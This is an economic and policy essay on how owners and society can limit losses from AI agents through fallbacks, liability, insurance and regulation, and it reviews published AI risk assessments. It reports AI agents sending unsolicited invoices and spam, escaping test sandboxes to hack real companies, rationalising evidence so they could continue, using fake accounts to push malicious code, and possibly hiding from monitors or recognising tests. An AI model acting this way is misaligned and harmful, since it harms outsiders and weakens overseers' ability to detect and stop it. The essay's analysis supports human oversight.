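| Premises and staff | The owner, the landlord and the staff | Rent and wages while the firm is closed | False instructions to staff |

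1. For each switch, name a person who can use it tonight without the agents' help, and a second person in case the first is unavailable. If the only name is a vendor's support desk, find out how long it takes to respond.
2. Test the switches for the computers and bank accounts without warning. The drill that tests whether staff can work without agents is a good opportunity.
3. Compare the time each switch takes with how quickly the agents could move money or data. If the bank needs two days to freeze an account that the agents can empty in an hour, lower the account's transfer limit.
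4. Work out what a permanent shutdown would leave. If the assets would sell for 25 but broken contracts would cost 15, the limit on the loss is 90.
5. Decide in advance what would justify a shutdown, and write it down. Since a shutdown would leave 10 in this case, the owner should expect to hesitate even if the agents deliver only 20, and should decide now whether somebody else ought to have the authority to act.

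## Counting harm to outsiders beyond the value of the firm

Replacing agents, checking their figures and switching them off all protect the owner. Customers, neighbours and strangers can lose far more than the firm is worth, and limited liability prevents them from recovering the excess from its shareholders.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they can't pay what a court orders them to. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with a liability of $100,000 exactly like one with a liability of $30,000, because either would take everything. Such people are too careless and take up too many risky activities. One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

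Suppose a firm worth 100 has a 2 percent chance of causing harm of 500, so the expected harm is 10. After an accident, a court could take the whole firm but nothing more, so the owner expects to lose only 2. A precaution costing 5 would remove the risk.

| | Owner expects to have | Outsiders expect to lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 98 | 8 | 90 |
| Precaution | 95 | 0 | 95 |

The precaution is worth 5 to society but costs the owner 3, so an owner who cares only about money won't buy it.

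Perfect control over the agents would not protect outsiders, because agents that did exactly what this owner wants would skip the precaution. The agency loss would be zero, but outsiders would still expect to lose 8. If the agents bought the precaution against the owner's wishes, the owner's loss of 3 would count as residual loss under Jensen and Meckling's definition, even though society would gain 5. An owner who gets better at controlling agents may therefore make outsiders less safe.

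The same problem affects the decision to use agents at all. If the agents add 6 to the owner's wealth but create this risk, the owner gains about 4 and society loses 4. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen across the economy, as firms that deploy unverified agents keep the gains and pass the risk to everyone else.

### When harm becomes loss of control

Harm to outsiders can arise in three quite different situations.

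- The agents harm outsiders while serving the owner, for instance by skipping the precaution. The owner could stop them but has little reason to.
- The agents harm both the owner and outsiders, perhaps by diverting computing power to a project of their own and exposing customers' records in the process. The owner can stop them and wants to.
- Nobody can stop the agents, whoever they are harming.

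Only the last of these is loss of control. An AI army that obeys a president's order to close the legislature is extremely dangerous, but it is not out of control in this sense, because the president could call it off.

Official definitions of loss of control differ in how much they require. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote with the backing of 30 countries, requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk more broadly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that ignored one shutdown command in twenty would arguably meet the European definition, but it would not meet the Safety Report's, because somebody could repeat the command.

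The European wording is more useful to a regulator who wants to act early. The stricter wording marks the point where agency loss stops being the right measure. If nobody can act against the agents, the owner has no fallback, and the owner's loss is almost useless as a measure of the damage.

Suppose a firm is worth 100 and its agents do harm worth 2 a day. If somebody stops them after 30 days, the harm is 60 and the firm can pay for it. After a year the harm is 730, but the owner has lost only 100 and would lose no more even if nobody ever stopped the agents. By then it matters much more how fast the harm is growing, whether anything else could end it, and how much of it people could repair.

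### Bills for work that nobody ordered

The Bottleneck Labs experiment, in which seven agents started businesses with $300 each, shows on a small scale how harm can exceed an agent's resources. Two of the agents billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work they had not asked for. The agent running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 billed $12,350 of this, about 41 times its starting money. The agent running Grok 4.5 billed the other $81, but it also sent unwanted emails to hundreds of job seekers, one of whom complained publicly of getting about three a day.

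The agents had instructions to make as much money as they could. In its written reasoning, Qwen considered whether an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive, then concluded it was a legitimate way to follow up a free sample. This looks like harm to outsiders on the owner's behalf, although the owner plainly didn't want it.

Bottleneck Labs learned of the problem when recipients complained about the Qwen agent's emails, and it then stopped the agent and voided all the invoices. It put its own losses at nearly $3,200, mostly from running the models. If the strangers had paid their invoices, the experiment would have looked more successful.

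### Break-ins during security tests

More serious harm came from tests of how well AI models can hack. Testers usually ask a model to break into a fictional company inside a sealed environment. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had reached the internet and broken into real organizations.

OpenAI reported the first case on July 21. While trying to cheat on a test, its models had escaped the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

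That prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found.

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then got further into that company's systems.
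- An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems that January.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had made this false. In September Anthropic changed its mind. It had relied too much on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been willing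 to do harm to finish a task. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had concealed anything, coordinated with other agents or pursued goals beyond the task. It was investigating its own product, but it has also given METR wide access to investigate independently. Anthropic's findings also show a risk for owners who use AI to supervise AI. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it also misclassified the situation as not real. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen would have caught it.

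On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error can't explain this incident.

Meta's case involved the same outside evaluator, Irregular, and the same kind of error. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) relays a report that the model had altered an unnamed company's internal systems. Irregular replied that the incident involved no escape or sophisticated attack. Meta said it was still investigating and promised a full account.

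Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in late July Irregular told the developers involved. Google contacted the affected companies and confirmed the incidents publicly in September, after a newspaper had reported them. Google had thought the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

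Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. That is better than continuing, but it might not stop every time. Anthropic's research model had also stopped, but when researchers re-ran the episode from earlier points, it continued the attack most of the time.

The break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google don't meet the Safety Report's definition of loss of control, because the developers could have ended the tests at any time. But the developers didn't know they needed to, and an agent can do a victim just as much harm when nobody is watching it as when nobody can stop it. Anthropic's runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the security specialist Katie Moussouris told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback by how long the companies took to notice.

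### Strict liability and its limit at the firm's assets

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In the example, the firm has only 100, so any harm beyond that costs the owner nothing. The owner would therefore buy a precaution that removed the risk only if it cost less than 2. The precaution costing 5 would be worthwhile only if the firm had assets of at least 250.

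A negligence rule, under which only careless firms pay, can do somewhat better. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs 1.5 and halves the chance of an accident to 1 percent. The owner refuses it under strict liability, where it saves only 1, but accepts it under negligence, where it removes all liability and saves 2. Shavell proves that negligence therefore gets proper care from some firms that are too poor for strict liability to give them enough incentive. But a court has to know what proper care is, which is hard to say for AI agents, and the victims of a careful firm get nothing.

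Both rules also depend on victims tracing and proving the harm. If they can do so for only a quarter of it, a firm that does harm of 20 pays 5 on average. Courts could correct this by awarding four times the harm in each proven case, but a firm with assets of 100 could pay such awards only for harm of up to 25. Unproven harm may be common with AI agents. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring and enforcement can keep up with agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

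### Insurance and minimum capital

Compulsory insurance can make a firm take account of harm up to the amount insured. If the firm must buy cover for 500, a fair premium is 10 without the precaution and nothing with it, so the firm saves money by spending 5 on the precaution. Few such owners would buy the cover voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would go toward harm they would not otherwise have to pay for.

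This works only if the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise the premium is the same, and an insured firm has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, which at least risks losing its own 100. An insurer can check fairly easily whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, but it would be much harder to check for a reckless disposition, which Anthropic's own tests before release failed to reveal at this severity.

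Insurance also stops working when too many claims arrive together. Suppose 1,000 such firms each pay a premium of $10 million. If their accidents are independent, about 20 firms have one, and the $10 billion in premiums covers the claims. If all 1,000 use the same model and a single fault affects them all, there is a 2 percent chance of $500 billion in claims, fifty times what the insurer collected.

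A minimum capital rule instead makes the firm hold the money itself. With 500 at stake, the owner expects to lose 10 without the precaution, so buys it. The rule works for harm up to the required amount, but it shuts out firms that could easily afford the expected harm of 10 but don't have 500. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, treats this exclusion as a drawback of both policies.

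Capital requirements also conflict with the advice to keep cash away from agents. A firm that holds an extra 400 for possible victims gives its agents 400 more to waste or steal. The money should therefore sit in an account that the agents can't use.

### Making developers pay

Courts or legislators could also hold the developer liable for what its model does. Shavell's analysis of extending liability to third parties suggests that this will reduce risk to the extent that the developer has money to lose and can control the agents. A developer worth 50,000 could pay for at most 100 accidents of 500 each, and a fault in a widely used model could easily cause more than that at once.

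A strong argument for this remedy is that the developer can retrain the model and its customers usually can't. But developers don't choose what customers ask for. Alibaba, for example, did not tell Qwen to make as much money as possible. Developers also can't recall copies of a model they have let people download. Responsibility may also be hard to divide. Anthropic accepts that both it and Irregular could have prevented the break-ins by checking the environment properly.

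### Punitive damages for near misses

Some harm would be too large for any firm, insurer or developer to pay for. To deal with such harm, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could have gone much worse, the court would add these damages for the risk of the larger harm.

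Suppose a firm is worth 100, and its agents have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that does harm of 50,000 and a 10 percent chance of a near miss that does harm of 1. The expected harm from the catastrophe is 50. To make the firm bear this, a court would have to add punitive damages of 500 for each near miss, since 10 percent of 500 is 50. The firm would therefore need insurance for about 500 instead of 50,000. Without insurance, it could pay 1 for the near miss and 99 in punitive damages, enough to cover the risk of a catastrophe of up to 9,900, or 99 times the firm's value.

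The proposal reaches much further than any other form of liability, but it depends on near misses that happen more often than catastrophes and have the same causes. It would do nothing about agents that behave well until they can do serious damage. Judges would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for people who acted maliciously or recklessly, a requirement Weil wants to relax. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In the example, that limit would cap punitive damages at 9, so the firm would face an average cost of 0.9 instead of 50.

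Weil's proposal could also encourage secrecy. Anthropic searched its own records and reported break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed. A developer facing damages of 500 for each break-in it found might decide not to look. The proposal would probably work better if firms also had a duty to report incidents and paid lower damages when they reported their own.

### Direct regulation

A regulator can require the precaution before the firm may operate. This works for harm of any size, whatever the firm's assets, if the regulator knows which precaution is needed and can check that the firm has taken it. Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, so an inspection rule for those environments might well have prevented them, but a rule against reckless dispositions would be much harder to write.

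Rules can also leave out important systems. Reuters reported that in August 2026 the Trump administration told developers its planned voluntary testing would not cover models that anyone can download. Developers are least able to withdraw these models after something goes wrong.

Firms take too many risks even under a good rule, because a firm that complies does not pay for the harm that remains. If the required precaution only halves the risk in the example, the expected loss to outsiders is still 4 for each firm that operates. Shavell sees the flaws in each policy as a reason to combine several.

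Liability for a loss of control can work only as a deterrent, because afterwards there may be nobody able to pay and no court able to collect. Regulators can forbid a system or order a shutdown while that is still possible. The owner may have no reason to shut the system down voluntarily. Suppose the agents are worth 50 to the owner and do 80 of harm that the victims can't prove, while a shutdown would leave the owner with 25. The owner will keep the agents running, so someone who also counts the harm to the victims needs the authority to switch them off.

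## Putting the checks together when limits fail at the same time

One working fallback is enough to keep the owner from losing everything. The chance that all the fallbacks fail depends mostly on whether they fail for separate reasons.

### Four limits and one shared cause

Suppose an owner relies on replacement, exit, an asset sale, and a mandatory payout that gets money out of the firm before the agents can lose it. Suppose each limit has a 10 percent chance of failing when the owner needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

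Now suppose that a single cause, with a probability of 5 percent, disables all four limits. The chance of losing them all is then at least 5 percent, which is 500 times what it would be if they failed independently. Each limit could still fail 10 percent of the time overall, if its chance of failing for other reasons is about 5.3 percent. An owner who tested the limits one at a time would therefore get the same results whether or not they shared a cause of failure.

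Adding a fifth limit that also fails 10 percent of the time would cut the chance of total failure from 5 to 0.5 percent if the shared cause could not affect it, but would make almost no difference if the shared cause disabled it too. Several protections for minority shareholders in Bulgaria had a shared cause of failure, since one controller with 51 percent of the votes could override them.

The owner must also learn of the loss and be able to act in time. If each of these conditions independently fails 10 percent of the time, the owner has no protection in at least 19 percent of cases, however many fallbacks there are. A mandatory payout is a partial exception, since the owner keeps whatever has already been paid out.

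### How one agent can disable several limits

An agent can become a shared cause without planning to. Each step may look like a sensible way to save money.

1. The agent does the bookkeeping, so it also writes the reports. The owner now learns of a loss only if the agent reports it.
2. The agent builds the software that the business runs on. Nobody else understands this software, so a successor would cost more to install and a buyer would pay less for the assets.
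3. The agent takes over work that kept the staff in practice. They become less able to run the firm, and also less able to notice that a report looks wrong.
4. The owner gets worried and asks for an audit and a quote for a replacement. The auditor's tools and the replacement both use the same family of models as the agent, so they may share its blind spots or its disposition.

| Link | What it weakens | What would break it |
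|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the reports | The owner's chance of learning of a loss, and so every fallback | Figures that come directly from banks and customers |
| Only the agent understands the systems | Replacement and asset sale | Trial handovers, and tests that people wrote independently |
| The agent does the staff's work | Exit, and people's ability to question reports | Regular work without AI, and surprise drills |
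| Substitutes and auditors come from the same model family | Replacement and audits | Separately trained models, with people choosing what to check |

The last link is probably the hardest to break, because changing vendors may not help much. Chen found that errors on a mix of tests correlated at 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

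There is also some evidence of similar misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall that models from across the industry had misbehaved in their experiments a year earlier. Their new case studies include models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Case studies like these show that models can misbehave but don't measure how often they do, so the 5 percent in the calculation can't come from them.

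An owner can look for shared causes of failure by listing every check and fallback, along with the people and systems each one needs. The owner then assumes that one model family is untrustworthy and crosses out every entry it wrote, runs or reviews. The best remaining fallback sets the limit on agency costs. Repeating this for a vendor bankruptcy is also useful, since even an honest vendor's failure could remove the agents, their substitutes and the auditor's tools on the same day.

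### The running example in three stages

At first, AI agents handle billing and customer email while people keep the books. Then the firm comes to depend on the agents. They write the reports and most of the software, half the staff have left, and competitors have cut prices by 10 percent. Eventually agents do every job, prices are 20 percent below their original level, and closing the firm would mean breaking contracts, at a cost of 15.

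The values of exit follow from the fall in prices, as before. The switching costs and the other losses are invented. The substitute loses more at each stage because it would control more of the firm, so the same faults would do more damage.

| | Early adoption | Dependence | Full staffing by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Loss under the substitute | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| **Value of replacement** | 90 | 55 | 10 |
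| **Value of exit** | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| **Value of an asset sale** | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Limit on the loss | 10 | 45 | 90 |
| What the agents deliver | 95 | 80 | 40 |
| What the reports show | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Limit the owner believes in | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The owner estimated the value of the fallbacks only at the start and has seen no reason to do it again. The reports have always shown 95, so the owner still believes that at most 10 is at risk. When AIs fill every position, even 90 is too optimistic, because it assumes that the owner finds out.

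Learning only part of the truth can leave the owner worse off. Suppose that during the dependence stage the owner discovers that the agents deliver 80, but still thinks replacement is worth 90. The owner will switch and end up with 55. A trial handover would have revealed the higher switching cost before the owner committed to replacing the agents.

Christiano's scenario has a similar sequence, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a comparable one across whole societies. In the firm, the best time to act is during early adoption, when the loss is only 5 and the owner has the least reason to worry.

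### Which surviving limit matters most

To see which repair is worth most, we can start from full staffing by AI and change one assumption at a time.

| Change | Best fallback | Limit, if the owner learns the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 |
| People can still do the work | 10 | 90 |
| Closing the firm breaks no contracts | 25 | 75 |
| The substitute is faithful | 40 | 60 |
| Switching costs only 10 | 60 | 40 |

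Skilled staff make no difference on their own, because exit is worth nothing at these prices.

Cheap switching helps most here only because the switching cost of 60 is larger than the substitute's loss of 30. Replacement is worth 100 minus both, so an owner should work on whichever is larger. Fixing both would bring the limit back to 10.

But none of these repairs helps while the agents write the figures, because the owner would never use the better fallback. The owner therefore needs accurate figures first, even though on their own they lower the limit only from 100 to 90.

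A mandatory payout can also help limit the owner's loss. Agents that deliver 40 bring in 4 a year, so they would miss a required payment of 7 in the first year, which would expose the false reports. If they delivered 7 a year to avoid that, the owner's loss would fall from 60 to 30.

### What limits the damage at present

Losses may also stay small because the agents aren't yet capable of causing larger ones. If the agents could take at most 20 whatever the owner did, the owner of the fully AI-staffed firm could lose only 20, even though the fallbacks would allow a loss of 90. An owner who saw only small losses might wrongly credit the fallbacks.

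The best public evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which depends heavily on its own agents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that enters the company's production systems. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's statement that Claude leads 26 percent of AI development tasks. These figures put Anthropic somewhere between early adoption and full staffing by AI.

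Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Its main argument rests on eight claims.

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably can't get around oversight without leaving evidence.
- The misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about has a low expected harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, but Anthropic expects little harm from it.
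- If a model did try something harmful, Anthropic would probably stop it in time. The model would have to make several attempts, some of them would fall under monitoring, and Anthropic would catch at least one.
- The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the main ways a catastrophe could happen, and that the risk of someone deliberately building in misalignment is low.

These layers of protection are less separate than they look, because much of the argument depends on the first claim. If models can hide what they do, the absence of observed misbehaviour is weak evidence that they are safe. Monitoring that has an independent 30 percent chance of catching each attempt will catch at least one of ten about 97 percent of the time. But if the model can tell where the monitoring is and avoid it, ten attempts are no easier to catch than one. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities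 among its argument's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

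The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, which makes the criticism more credible but doesn't make up for the limited evidence.

METR's position has been similar for at least a year. When it agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, it already relied on the models' limited capabilities. METR's (2026) main disagreement in March was that models' awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, points out that by August Anthropic had raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also mentions that Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier that was part of its safeguards against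 chemical and biological misuse. Evidently, a safeguard can be missing for a long time without visible trouble.

### How long a capability limit might last

A limit that depends on what agents can't do will weaken as they improve, even if the owner changes nothing. Suppose the most that agents could take is 20 now and doubles every year. It would pass 90 after about 26 months, and from then on only the fallbacks would limit the loss. If progress were twice as fast, this would happen after about 13 months.

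METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that such a doubling of the pace is realistic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In the example, that range would put the date between 9 and 20 months away. This is only an illustration, because progress on well-specified tasks may not bring an equal gain in the ability to take money or avoid detection.

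An owner may not know when the limit has gone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a November update from METR, says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models also score too well on Anthropic's best task-based tests for the tests to show further progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

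Outsiders see even less. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. For the later assessment of AI's effect on research, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions mean that anyone relying on METR's conclusions has to take most of that evidence on trust.

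### Whether limits can strengthen together

The best argument against this view is that a shared cause could also improve every limit at once, if developers learn to train faithful agents. Such an agent would write accurate reports, document its software and warn the owner when staff were losing their skills. Other copies of it would be reliable substitutes and honest auditors. In the calculation, better training that reduced the probability of the shared cause from 5 percent to 1 percent would also reduce the risk of total failure by a factor of five.

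In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, which would benefit an owner, or they may have realized that they were being tested, in which case their results could badly mislead an owner.

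In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees the same difficulty across the industry. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment tests.

Auditing now takes less human labor. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that after the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 380 years to read those 9.2 million at five minutes each. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

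Anthropic's first search, which also relied on an AI agent, had missed one of the four. The company came across the transcripts containing it only when an outside request led it to collect material to share with METR.

An owner can repeat a cheap audit many times, but repetition helps much only if the audits make different mistakes. Suppose the agents have a 5 percent chance of being unfaithful, and an independent audit catches 80 percent of unfaithful agents. One audit leaves a 1 percent chance of undetected unfaithfulness, and ten independent audits leave almost none. Now suppose the auditor shares the agents' faults, so that half the time it can't recognize the problem. One audit then leaves a 3 percent chance, and repeating it can't bring that below 2.5 percent.

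More vendors would help if their models failed in different ways, and more outside evaluators would help too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But if all four companies relied on the same evaluator, a flaw in its methods could affect them all.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check at all, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. That goes too far, since METR has already published criticism that an owner could use. Gyges is right about authority, though. METR can warn that a limit is failing, but someone else has to be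 able to act on the warning.
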